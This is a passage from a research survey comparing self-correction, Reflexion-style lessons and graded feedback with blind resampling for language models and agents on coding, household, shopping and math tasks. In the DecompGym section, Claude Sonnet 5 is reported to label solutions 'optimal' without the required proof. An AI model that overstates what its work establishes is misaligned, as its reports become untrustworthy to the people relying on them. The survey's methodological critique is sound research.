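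Few studies have compared repair with fresh programs at equal budgets on the strongest coding agents. A related study, *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 on 200 real software bugs. Barring the agents from running the projects' tests lowered the share of bugs solved by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This small drop limits how much these agents can have gained from test output on these bugs, but it doesn't show whether repair beats writing a fresh program, because the agents could still revise their code. Between 81% and 100% of the agents' failed solutions had passed the tests the agents chose to run, so in those cases the agents had no error message to work from.

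*RubricRefine* (2026) found a clearer advantage for revision with four OpenAI models that wrote programs to operate software tools. The feedback came from a checklist, or rubric, applied before the programs ran. One round of revision raised the success rate by 17 percentage points on average. Generating four additional fresh programs and using the same rubric to choose among them raised it by less. However, fresh programs help only if the rubric identifies a good one, so the comparison also reflects how well the rubric ranks programs.

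For longer tasks, the best mix of repair and fresh attempts may change with the budget. *SWE-Lego* (2026) varied how many steps an agent could take and how many separate attempts it could make at fixing a software bug. At equal running time, extra steps helped most at first. Once that benefit levelled off, further gains came mainly from fresh attempts. But an agent also needs steps to read the code and find the bug, so the early benefit is not all due to repair.

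### When should a diagnosis beat a fresh draw?

If repairing a failed program takes as much compute as writing a fresh one, the better choice is whichever is more likely to pass. A fresh program is the better choice when the model can solve the task but its failed draft took a bad approach, while repair is better when most of the draft is right and the error message shows which part is wrong.

Repair can have a larger advantage over a fresh program when the program is longer. Suppose a program has ten functions, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. A fresh program is then entirely right about 11% of the time, and two fresh programs give a 20% chance that at least one is right. If the tests identify the faulty functions and the model rewrites only those, each function has a 96% chance of being right after one repair, and the whole program has a 66% chance. The model doesn't need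 to understand its mistakes, because the gain comes from keeping the parts that work. The tasks in MBPP+ and HumanEval are short, so they leave little room for this gain.

Some errors also say more than others. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, the models eventually repaired about 77% of the HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name, and the message for such an error states which name is missing. They repaired only about 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong result. (The study doesn't report how often fresh programs would have solved the same problems, so these rates don't show where repair is the better choice.)

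*KernelBench* (2025) compares revision with repeated sampling on harder code. The models wrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and a kernel counted only if it was correct and faster than the standard version in the PyTorch library. Two models worked at three levels of difficulty with ten calls per task, which gives six comparisons. The study reports that revision won five of them, but that count uses the best of three kinds of feedback each time. With error messages and test results, revision won four, tied one and lost one. When the models saw only their previous kernel, revision won one, tied one and lost four, so the error messages and test results clearly mattered.

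The exception was DeepSeek-V3 at the middle level, where sampling ten fresh kernels solved 14% of the tasks and no kind of revision solved more than 7%. On 34 related tasks at the easiest level, though, the same model wrote no correct kernel in 100 attempts per task, so more sampling would probably not have helped.

Whether repair beats a fresh program can depend on the quality of the diagnosis. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. On the hardest problems, the rates were 14.7% and 3.7%. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were obviously wrong, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's errors, repair beat fresh GPT-3.5 programs at every budget, measured in programs generated. That measure leaves out the cost of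 using GPT-4, but the result suggests that GPT-3.5 could fix errors it couldn't diagnose.

Feedback can also help without diagnosing the failure. In Aphale and Singh's robot experiment, guidance matched to the failure beat blind resampling, 85.3% to 68.3%. But guidance meant for a different kind of failure on the same task did just as well, at 86.1%, and so did one fixed piece of advice for each task. The model seems to have benefited from general instructions that it could have had from the start. In a separate test, a prompt with such advice raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the prompt's wording also differed in other ways. On a task that required gripping a nut by its rim, unsuitable guidance to grasp objects at the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. For a model with 32 billion parameters, guidance and blind resampling solved the same 52 of 55 failed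 stacking tasks.

Building on earlier programs may help when programs are scored on a scale rather than as right or wrong. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested two simple methods on nine problems that ask for the best possible bound, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system for improving programs, on four problems, and a method that based new programs on earlier ones did so on six.

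### The tests do the choosing

Blind resampling is guided search rather than self-correction, even when it outperforms repair. A repair loop that continues until the tests pass is also guided search, so Verma's experiment compares two ways of producing candidates for the same search. Without tests, the smallest model could not identify the passing programs that raised its score to 74.9%, and a user would get one program that passes about as often as the first attempt did.

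Users often have only a few examples of what a program should do. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced that situation in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* with 100 competitive programming tasks whose scoring tests were kept hidden. Five low-cost models each wrote two fresh programs per task, and the system kept whichever passed more of the public examples. This raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average, with 31 tasks gained across the five models and none lost.

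Two of the models also revised their own programs, using their own critiques rather than a failing test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had almost no room to improve, fell from 99% to 98%. Qwen3-Next stayed at 76%, while choosing between two fresh programs raised it to 82%. Revision cost 2.5 cents per task, compared with 3.8 cents for choosing between two programs.

In another comparison, each model wrote three fresh programs per task, and at least one was correct in 457 of 500 cases. Using the public examples to choose among the three yielded a correct program in 453 of those cases. When the model read all three and picked one, it chose a correct program in only 376. Many of these misses occurred because the model returned no usable choice, but defaulting to the first available program raised the total only to 437.

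## Do agents that reflect on failure beat agents that simply retry?

An agent may take dozens of actions before it succeeds or fails. After a failure, it can start the task again instead of fixing the failed attempt. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the agent writes itself a lesson after each failure and reads it before the next attempt. The natural control is memory-free retry, the agent version of blind resampling, in which the agent starts again with only the original prompt. A lesson doesn't contain the failed work, so it may anchor the agent less than a failed program in the prompt would, but a wrong lesson can still mislead the agent.

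### How Reflexion works

In Reflexion, an actor attempts the task and an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do next time. The environment then resets, and the actor tries again with that account in its prompt. The prompt holds only the latest accounts, usually one to three.

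Shinn and colleagues tested the method on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which the agent types commands and reads descriptions of the result. In one task, the agent must examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug from desk 1, which also has a lamp, but then walks to desk 2 and tries to switch on a lamp there, which fails. It then writes a lesson that the lamp is on desk 1 and that it should find the lamp first. On the second trial, it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. Because the room is the same after the reset, the lesson lets the agent skip a search that an agent without memory would have to repeat.

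With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks within 12 trials, 22 percentage points more than a baseline that retried without writing lessons. For both, a simple rule ended a trial when the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. The baseline also got the same resets, but it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Because the baseline controls for retrying, the result is fairly good evidence that the lessons helped.

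### A baseline that never recovered

The evidence from HotpotQA's multi-fact questions is weaker. After each trial, software compared the agent's answer with the stored one and counted only an exact match as a success. The agent retried the questions it had got wrong until it had failed three times in a row. Shinn and colleagues wrote that Reflexion corrected mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". The agent never saw that answer, but the comparison with it determined which questions the agent retried, and the agent learned each time that it had been wrong. This is the Reflexion experiment that Kamoi and colleagues classed as unrealistic.

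Shinn and colleagues also ran a retry baseline here, and they report that at temperature 0.7, no baseline agent ever solved a question it had failed on the first trial. In their tests with an agent that could search Wikipedia, three models got between 26% and 39% of 100 questions right without Reflexion, which left each with at least 61 to retry. If those questions had even a 5% average chance of success on a retry, a model would have about a 4% chance of solving none of them in a single round, and a lower chance over more rounds. Solving none would be normal with greedy decoding, but it is hard to explain at temperature 0.7. It also contrasts with AlfWorld, where plain retries kept solving new tasks for about six trials.

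If the baseline never improves, all of the reflecting agent's improvement after the first trial appears to come from reflection. For the agent with access to Wikipedia, the reported gain was 12 points with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 25 points with an older model.

Later work found a smaller advantage or none. *MAR* (2025) repeated the HotpotQA experiment and got 44% with Reflexion and 32% without it, compared with 51% and 34% in the original. Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, gave each method the same dollar budget and let it retry unsolved tasks until the money ran out. Retrying a plain step-by-step reasoning prompt, with no reflection on earlier failures, was more cost-efficient than Reflexion.

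Potamitis and Arora also found that higher temperatures made retries more productive on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. At temperature 1.0, the step-by-step prompt solved all 100 puzzles with half the budget.

Some recent papers make the role of the answer key explicit. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tested Reflexion on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and reported its first trial separately from "oracle-stopped Reflexion", which stops at the first exact match or after five trials. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the paper's own method scored 11.0 points above Reflexion's first trial on a measure that gives credit for partly matching answers, but 0.9 points below the oracle-stopped version. The extra trials therefore raised Reflexion's score by almost 12 points, though this comparison can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the extra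 attempts.

### Equal numbers of trials

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a test designed to separate those two effects. All methods share the same first trial on each task, so none benefits from a luckier first attempt. If that trial fails, each method gets up to five more and stops at the first success. The control method retries with no memory of earlier trials.

They used two existing collections of tasks. MiniWoB has small web tasks such as filling in forms, and each trial uses a new example of the same kind of task. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that meets a request, and the request stays the same in every trial. The table shows the share of tasks that each method solved within six trials.

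| Tasks and model | First trial | Memory-free retry | Reflexion | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.5% | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (-0.6 to +4.1) |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 61.7% | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (-0.3 to +8.1) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 62.3% | 82.5% | 81.2% | -1.3 (-3.3 to +0.8) |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.0% | 45.0% | 51.0% | +6.0 (0.0 to +12.0) |
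| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 28.0% | 39.0% | 55.0% | +16.0 (+8.0 to +25.0) |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 33.0% | 50.0% | 46.0% | -4.0 (-12.0 to +4.0) |

Reflexion gained between 12 and 27 points in every row, but when compared with memory-free retry, it led in four rows and trailed in two. Only its 16-point lead, on WebShop with GPT-5.4 nano, is clearly more than chance. Retry achieved 11 of Reflexion's 27 points there, so the lessons probably did help. On MiniWoB, retry achieved at least 86% of Reflexion's gain with every model.

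That success contrasts with the WebShop experiment by Shinn and colleagues, who stopped after four trials without signs of improvement. They found their agent's lessons unhelpful and thought shopping searches required more variety than it could produce. The newer results suggest that whether lessons help depends partly on the model. With GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion did worse than retry on both sets of tasks. So did a method adapted from Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a running summary of lessons. An adaptation of ACE, which collects strategies in a playbook, beat retry in five of the six settings but lost by 5 points on WebShop with GLM-4.7-FlashX.

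The comparison gives each method the same number of trials but not the same number of tokens. Reflexion used 1.2 to 3.6 times as many tokens as retry, and the ratio was highest in the setting where Reflexion led by 16 points. With as many tokens as Reflexion, the retry agent could have made more attempts. To close the 16-point gap, though, it would have had to solve 16 of its 61 unsolved requests, after solving only 11 of 72 in its first five retries.

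### Using a lesson or exploring

A failed attempt can suggest a good next step, but it can also leave the agent stuck on a wrong explanation of the failure. In one WebShop task, the agent bought a foundation in the requested shade, but the product didn't meet the request. With Reflexion, it looked at another product once, then returned to the first for the remaining four trials, without success. It should have chosen the same shade of a different product.

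An invented example shows why the number of retries matters. Suppose an agent has failed once at each of 100 tasks, and a fresh attempt at any of them has a 20% chance of success. The lesson it draws from the failure is right for 40 tasks, where it raises the chance to 80%, and wrong for the other 60, where it lowers the chance to zero. With one retry, the agent would solve 32 tasks on average if it followed its lessons and 20 if it started fresh. With five retries, it would solve only 40 by following its lessons, because it would keep following the wrong ones, and 67 by starting fresh each time. If it followed each lesson once and then ignored it for the other four retries, it would solve 72.

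Bai and colleagues tested this trade-off with GPT-4o-mini on AlfWorld and HotpotQA. In the replay experiment, the agent wrote a lesson after each failure, but a random draw decided whether it would see its lessons on the next trial. They compared probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75% with agents that always or never saw lessons. The first trial was again the same for all. For the two extremes, the share of tasks solved by each trial was:

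| Tasks and lessons | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, always shown | 36.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | – |
| HotpotQA, never shown | 36.0% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% | – |
| AlfWorld, always shown | 56.7% | 68.7% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| AlfWorld, never shown | 56.7% | 64.2% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 71.6% | 74.6% |

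On HotpotQA, memory-free retry solved 14 of the 64 questions that the agent had first got wrong. That is 14 more than the baseline in the original paper, and slightly more than the 12-point gain that Shinn and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Retry finished one question in 100 ahead of reflection, with an interval from 5 points in favour of retry to 3 in favour of reflection. Reflection was therefore not clearly worse, but retrying without it produced nearly all of its apparent gain.

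On AlfWorld, lessons helped early. On the second trial, the agent with lessons solved 16 of the 58 remaining tasks, while the memory-free agent solved 10. After the third trial, the agent with lessons solved nothing more, while the memory-free agent solved another 10. Some of this is a selection effect, because the agent with lessons had fewer tasks left and they were probably harder. An agent that saw its lessons 75% of the time did better than both, finishing at 81.3%. Its average score over the six trials was 7.1 points above that of memory-free retry, and the interval for this difference excludes zero even after allowing for the choice among several probabilities. On HotpotQA, however, showing lessons 75% of the time gave the lowest final score of the five probabilities tested, 45%, so it isn't a generally good setting.

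Lessons did make the agents vary their actions. On AlfWorld, agents exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in 37.6% of trials when they didn't see their lessons, compared with 10.9% when they did. On HotpotQA, the rates were 20.0% and 4.9%. Verma found the opposite with code, where seeing the failed program led to more near copies. None of the agents' 461 exact repeats succeeded, but most changed sequences failed too, so an agent can vary its actions while keeping the same wrong idea. The many repeats suggest that memory-free retry would be a stronger competitor at a higher temperature.

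The schedules solved different tasks. The best single schedule recovered 33 of the 58 AlfWorld failures, while all five together recovered 49. Bai and colleagues see this as a reason to combine lessons with exploration. But five runs of any one schedule would also solve more tasks than a single run, so part of the difference would arise without mixing schedules. To measure the benefit of mixing, experimenters would need to compare one run of each of the five schedules with five runs of one schedule.

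Their own method, VEX², asks a language model to divide the remaining trials among several plans. For the foundation, it gave three trials to a different product, two to checking the first product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. The agent succeeded on its next trial. VEX² scored 1.6 to 17 points higher than memory-free retry in all six main settings, and four of the leads were clearly more than chance. It also used at least 1.5 times as many tokens as retry in every setting, and over four times as many in one.

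### Is the written lesson the useful part?

The quality of a lesson depends on how well the agent understands its failure. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs from Reflexion runs on AlfWorld with GPT-3.5. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one lesson, the agent kept writing nearly the same one. None of the 121 lessons from these tasks mentioned the object that the agent was supposed to handle. In the most extreme case, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. The correct task appeared at the start of every trial, but all 14 of the agent's lessons were about a tomato and a microwave.

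Dixit and colleagues reran these 16 tasks without memory, and the agent solved two on the first trial that had taken seven and eight trials with memory. They conclude that memory had hurt the agent on those two tasks. The evidence is weak because it rests on only two tasks, and because a Reflexion agent also has no lessons to use in its first trial. Without memory, the agent still failed the other 14 tasks after ten trials, so wrong lessons were not the agent's only problem.

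An agent could also read the record of its failed attempt instead of a lesson drawn from it. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues found that adding a written reflection raised accuracy by 8 points over showing the most recent attempt alone. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, the Python repair experiment described earlier, found no such advantage. Plain retries fixed 29.8% of the failures, retries with the lesson fixed 37.2%, and retries with the shortened transcript from which the model had written the lesson fixed 39.2%. None of these differences is statistically significant. A larger model from the same family also did slightly better with the transcript than with the lesson.

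That experiment shows how early looks at the data can mislead. After 46 of the 75 tasks, the transcript's lead over a plain retry was 18.6 points and seemed highly significant. The experimenters still completed the planned set, as they had said they would. On the remaining 29 tasks, the transcript did 5.9 points worse than a plain retry, and its overall lead fell to 9.4 points.

Checking the repairs against each project's full set of tests also changed the ranking. Retries given the transcript were more likely to fail tests other than those for the bug. When only repairs without such failures were counted, retries given the lesson led plain retries by 7.2 points and retries given the transcript by 5.0, although chance could still explain both leads.

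### When the feedback names the defect

*DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared reflection with fresh starts over up to ten attempts. Twelve models wrote programs for 81 optimisation problems, such as cutting ordered widths from as few pieces of material as possible. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits a large problem into a master problem and smaller subproblems. It also had to finish within a minute and come within 1% of the best possible result. A separate language model, the judge, read the code to check that it used the method.

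The first attempt succeeded in 853 of the 972 combinations of model and problem. Reflection and fresh starts both began from the same 119 failures and stopped at the first success. In a fresh start, the model received only the original task. In reflection, the model first read the failed program, its output and the judge's reasons, and wrote advice. For the next attempt, it received this advice and the old program.

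| Attempts allowed | Solved with fresh starts | Solved with reflection | Reflection's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 853 | 853 | 0 |
| 2 | 920 | 947 | 27 |
| 3 | 936 | 963 | 27 |
| 10 | 963 | 970 | 7 |

One retry with reflection solved 94 of the 119 failures, and one fresh start solved 67. Fresh starts narrowed the gap with more attempts but never overtook reflection in total, and they needed ten attempts to match what reflection achieved in three. An experiment that allowed two attempts would therefore show a clear advantage for reflection, but with ten attempts both approaches would be above 99%.

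Cheng and colleagues also report that 66% of all reflection retries succeeded, compared with 39% of fresh starts. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because an approach that solves fewer tasks early makes more of its later attempts on the hardest ones. On the first retry, when both approaches were retrying the same failed tasks, reflection succeeded 79% of the time and fresh starts 56%.

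Most of the early lead came from one model and one rule. The instructions told the models to label a solution "optimal" only if the program had proved that no better one existed. Claude Sonnet 5 often broke this rule, and that model accounts for 17 of the 27 problems in reflection's lead. On one cutting problem, its first program found a solution with 87 pieces, which was the best possible, but labeled it optimal without proof. After reading the judge's reasons, the model wrote a program that found the same 87 pieces and checked the proof before using the label. Without those reasons, it made the same mistake in all ten attempts. If unproved claims had counted as successes, reflection's lead after two attempts would have been 8 problems instead of 27.

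Other models gained less. With two or three attempts, GPT-6 Luna solved one more problem by starting fresh than by reflecting, but with ten attempts it solved three more by reflecting. Most of its failures were valid solutions that were too far from the best possible value, and the only feedback it received on these was that the result had to improve. Reflection increased token use for nine of the eleven models with comparable token counts, although it reduced Claude Sonnet 5's average working time from 121 to 108 seconds per problem.

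The type of feedback made a large difference. When the judge had rejected the method and explained why, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases, while the next fresh start succeeded in 38 of 101. When the feedback reported only that the result wasn't good enough, reflection succeeded in 25 of 64 cases. The two kinds of failure may differ in how hard they are to repair. The model always received the judge's reasons, the old program and its own advice together, so the experiment can't show how much its reflection added to the judge's explanation.

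## What does a model gain from knowing that, where or why it is wrong?

Suppose a model has answered $37.50 to the question about Terry's yogurts, where the right answer is $75. Someone who knows this could send it one of four messages, each more informative than the last:

- Your answer is wrong.
- The error is in the last multiplication.
- You multiplied the cost per day by the number of packs.
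- The answer is $75.

Telling the model only that its answer is wrong is placebo feedback, and telling it where or why the answer is wrong is diagnostic feedback. Revealing the correct answer no longer tests whether the model can correct itself, because it only has to copy that answer.

The model gets another attempt whatever feedback it receives. To show that the model used the information in the feedback, an experiment needs a comparison group with less information but the same number of attempts and the same help from the answer key.

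### What is "wrong" worth?

Being told only that its answer is wrong gives a model at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. How much this helps depends on how many answers remain. If a model is only guessing between two possible answers, avoiding the rejected one makes the retry certain to succeed. With five possible answers, the chance of success rises from 20% to 25%, and with 1,000, it rises from 0.1% to 0.1001%. The benefit approaches zero as the number of possible answers grows.

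But models rarely spread their answers evenly. Let r be the chance that a fresh attempt gives the right answer, and w the chance that it gives the rejected answer again. A blind retry succeeds with probability r. If the model avoids the rejected answer and otherwise behaves the same, it succeeds with probability

r/(1 - w).

A model might answer an open question correctly 30% of the time and give one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. After that wrong answer, a retry without feedback has a 30% chance of success, but a retry that avoids the wrong answer has a 75% chance. If the model makes a different mistake each time, telling it that an answer is wrong adds almost nothing, because it was unlikely to repeat that answer anyway.

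The notice helps only if the model responds to it sensibly. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. At three stages of training, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seems to have treated the notice as an instruction to change its answer. A test that sends the notice only after wrong answers would have recorded the 6% as a gain and missed the losses.

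A notice can also make a model more likely to repeat its mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies this in agents built on small models. A record of a failed action marks it as a failure, but also puts it in the prompt, where the model may copy it. The paper measures the net effect as

G = ln(P before) - ln(P after),

where P is the probability that the model writes the failed action, before and after the record enters the prompt. If this probability rises from 20% to 40%, G is -0.69, and the feedback has backfired. To separate the two effects, the paper also considers a record of the same action with neutral feedback. Copying could likewise explain why the small code models tested by Verma did worse with placebo feedback than with blind resampling.

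### A notice that seemed to help only the larger model

In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) tested placebo feedback on the 1,319 word problems of GSM8K. They gave each method one budget of attempts for the whole set. One method retried each problem blindly until the model solved it, then moved on. Another also showed the model its previous answer and a notice that it was wrong. With a budget of 1,319 attempts, Llama 3.3 70B solved 39.9% of the problems with the notice and 25.1% with blind retries. Llama 3.1 8B solved 32.1% with the notice and 33.6% with blind retries.

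Meir and colleagues limited the notice to five repeats per problem, while blind retries could use much of the budget on a single hard problem. The results therefore do not establish that only the larger model could use the notice. The scores are also hard to reconcile with the five-repeat limit. The 70B model solves 93% of the problems at the first attempt, so if it moved on after five repeats, 1,319 attempts should have been enough to solve about 70% of them.

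The second comparison is cleaner because both methods allocated attempts the same way, going through the set in rounds and giving each unsolved problem one attempt per round. Reset-and-Discard, the allocation method that the paper proposes, works this way. With a budget of 2,638 attempts, the 70B model solved 97.5% of the problems with the notice and 97.0% without it, a difference of about seven problems. Its apparent benefit from the notice therefore came mostly from how the attempts were allocated. The 8B model solved about 53 fewer problems with the notice (94.2%) than without it (98.2%).

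### Did training teach correction or more varied guessing?

Chung, Du and Fu (2025), in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to respond to the notice. They gave a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters between one and five attempts at each training question, and told it after each failure that its answer was wrong. A second copy of the model trained on the same questions with one attempt each. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was:

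| Training | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Several attempts | 45.6% | 52.5% |
| One attempt | 42.3% | 43.2% |

The model trained on several attempts reached 53.8% with four attempts. On its second attempt, it fixed about 13% of its wrong answers, compared with less than 2% for the other model. This low rate suggests that the other model mostly repeated itself, so learning to give a different answer could account for much of the gap.

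The reward also encouraged variety, because a correct answer earned full marks on any attempt. Chung and colleagues intended this as an incentive to explore freely early on. A model could do well by giving its most probable answer first and its second most probable answer next.

In their own example, the model had to find c, given that x(3x + 1) is less than c exactly when x lies between -7/3 and 2. In its first attempt, it considered both 140/3 and 14 and chose 140/3. After the notice, it "re-evaluated" the problem and chose 14, which is right. It used the notice only to switch to the other candidate.

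Chung and colleagues did not compare this result with drawing two independent answers from each trained model and stopping at the first correct one, so the rise from 45.6% to 52.5% could come from a second try with more varied answers. This objection does not apply to the 3.3-point lead on the first attempt, because neither model had received any feedback yet.

### Knowing where the error is

A model can benefit from knowing where its error is without understanding the error, because it can keep the work that came before it. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and the first error is in step 6. If the model starts over, the new solution has a 35% chance of being right. If it keeps the first five steps and rewrites the rest, the chance is 59%. If it restarts from a step chosen at random, the chance is 28%, because four of the ten possible restarts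 leave the error in place.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding and correcting errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects that people swap. Human annotators marked the first error in most of them, with almost perfect agreement, and software marked most of the others. Five language models were asked to name the faulty step or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time.

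"Cannot find" was a slight overstatement even then. When GPT-4 reasoned about each step in turn, it was right on 91% of the object-tracking solutions but only 10% of the logical deduction ones. Asking for just a yes-or-no verdict on each step raised its accuracy on logical deduction to 68%, so the result depended heavily on the prompt. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeated the test with reasoning models and concluded that they are beginning to be able to identify their own errors, which makes the old result a poor guide to current models.

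To test correction, Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location of the error. Software cut the solution just before the faulty step, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. This fixed many wrong answers and made few right ones wrong. Google Research's blog post about the work, *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (2024), reports that restarting from a random step also helped, but less. The difference between the two gains shows how much knowing the location helps, beyond the benefit of resampling part of the solution. Because the software used the location, the result is weak evidence that the model could diagnose its own mistake.

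Estimating where the error is can help too. In *FLARE* (2026), adding a predicted faulty line to the test output raised success on LiveCodeBench programming problems from 50.3% to 54.9%.

### Is a ten-sample vote a fair control?

In Thought-ICS, Samanta and colleagues' method with numbered steps, the answer key shows only that the final answer is wrong, and the model has to find the faulty step itself. It then rewrites the solution from that point, up to ten times.

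Samanta and colleagues compared the results with a majority vote among ten fresh solutions. The table gives averages over their eight models. The last column shows what random guessing among all the options would achieve with the same first answers, the same key and ten retries.

| Question set | First answer | Ten-sample vote | Thought-ICS with the key | Random guesses with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
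| AMC23 | 49.1% | 62.2% | 71.6% | – |
| AIME | 23.5% | 32.0% | 40.9% | – |
| MATH, hardest level | 48.0% | 58.6% | 69.1% | – |
| CommonSenseQA (five options) | 79.3% | 82.9% | 91.5% | 97.8% |
| GPQA (four options) | 36.3% | 39.4% | 68.5% | 96.4% |
| MathQA (five options) | 70.9% | 81.8% | 89.6% | 96.9% |

The vote is an unfair control for a method that uses the answer key. If three of the ten solutions are right and five agree on the same wrong answer, the vote fails, but a method that stops at the first right answer succeeds. Samanta and colleagues do describe the vote as a baseline "without verification". A fair control would count a question as solved if any of the fresh solutions was right, and Samanta and colleagues could have calculated this from the ten solutions they already had.

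On the three multiple-choice sets, random guessing with the answer key would beat Thought-ICS. The method's largest lead over the vote, 29 points, is on GPQA, where each question has only four options. On the three mathematics sets with open answers, guessing has almost no chance of success, and Thought-ICS leads the vote by 9 to 11 points. Generating fresh solutions and checking them with the same key might have closed that gap.

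The model also makes little use of the bare notice to avoid repeating itself. On questions that needed more than one correction, 47% of consecutive rounds ended in the same answer. This is not very surprising, because the notice appears only in the prompt for finding the error, and the model sees neither the notice nor the rejected answer when it writes the new continuation.

The numbered version's 34% lead in corrections over ordinary, unnumbered reasoning comes from a fairer comparison, in which both versions had the answer key and started from the same solutions. But in the unnumbered version the model had to quote the faulty passage, and 27% of its attempts to locate an error were unusable, compared with less than 1% for the numbered version. Each failure used up a correction attempt, so part of the numbered version's lead comes from having more usable attempts.

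### What happens when the feedback explains the error?

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested three levels of feedback over up to ten rounds. In the first, the model was told only that its answer was wrong. In the second, it wrote its own feedback after seeing the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback from the same information. Software masked the final answer so that the model could not simply copy it. The model did not retry questions it had answered correctly, so its score could not fall.

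Llama-4-Maverick did much better with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini than with only a notice that its answer was wrong. It scored 73.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher than with the notice, and 96.5% on the science questions of GPQA, 10.6 points higher. Both conditions had the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule, so the chance to try again can't explain these differences. But the feedback could include intermediate steps from the correct solution, so the model may have improved because it received part of the answer rather than because it understood its mistake.

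Even so, scores levelled off, usually after two to four rounds of rapid improvement. Jiang and colleagues estimated how high each score would go if the model used all the sound feedback it received. The best models finished 15% to 25% below that level on AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

The GPQA results show that the models did not make full use of the notice that an answer was wrong. With four options, a program that never repeats a rejected answer is certain to be right by its fourth attempt, and one that guesses at random and remembers nothing would score 94.4% in ten attempts. Llama-4-Maverick, given only the notice, scored 85.9%. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often stuck to one or two options even after repeated rejections.

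The Llama models ran at temperature 0, which encourages repetition. Raising the temperature each round helped little. The models then generated 25 answers per round, and software, rather than the model, discarded those that had already failed. This raised scores on both multiple-choice and open questions. The experiment had no blind-resampling group, so it can't show how much of the improvement under the bare notice came from drawing another answer.

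Jiang and colleagues blame most of the remaining errors on resistance to feedback. Another model, o4-mini, sorted the unsolved problems for them and attributed between 63% and 100% to this cause, depending on the task and model. But a model may follow an explanation and still be unable to carry out the next step. On multiplication in base 16, no model exceeded 20% after ten rounds, although the feedback could include every intermediate product and hid only the final sum. (Some of that feedback was also faulty.)

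In one example of resistance, Llama-4-Scout answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback was positive about its reference to Norman Borlaug, a wheat breeder, and included advice to look for the crop that came first. The model answered wheat again. It should have ruled out wheat, but the feedback gave it little help in choosing another crop.

Models can also be poor at turning a known answer into useful advice. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters saw the correct answer and wrote themselves a hint that did not reveal it. When they tried again with the hint, accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, and part of that gain may come from the extra attempt. Gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer, and many of the longer hints were repetitive or incoherent.

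### Which gains come from the information?

Information improved the results in two of these studies, as shown by the differences between grades of feedback in *Feedback Friction* and between true and random error locations in the work by Tyen and colleagues. The overall gains from Thought-ICS and multi-attempt training could also come from sampling another answer. Other recent studies compare the effects of information and resampling more directly.

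In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models rewrote responses that contained a planted defect. Compared with rewriting without feedback, they fixed 3% to 10% more cases when told there was a problem, 6% to 17% more when told what the problem was, and 9% to 32% more when told how to fix it. Every response got one rewrite, so these gains come from the information, not from extra attempts. However, planted defects may be easier to fix than a model's own mistakes.

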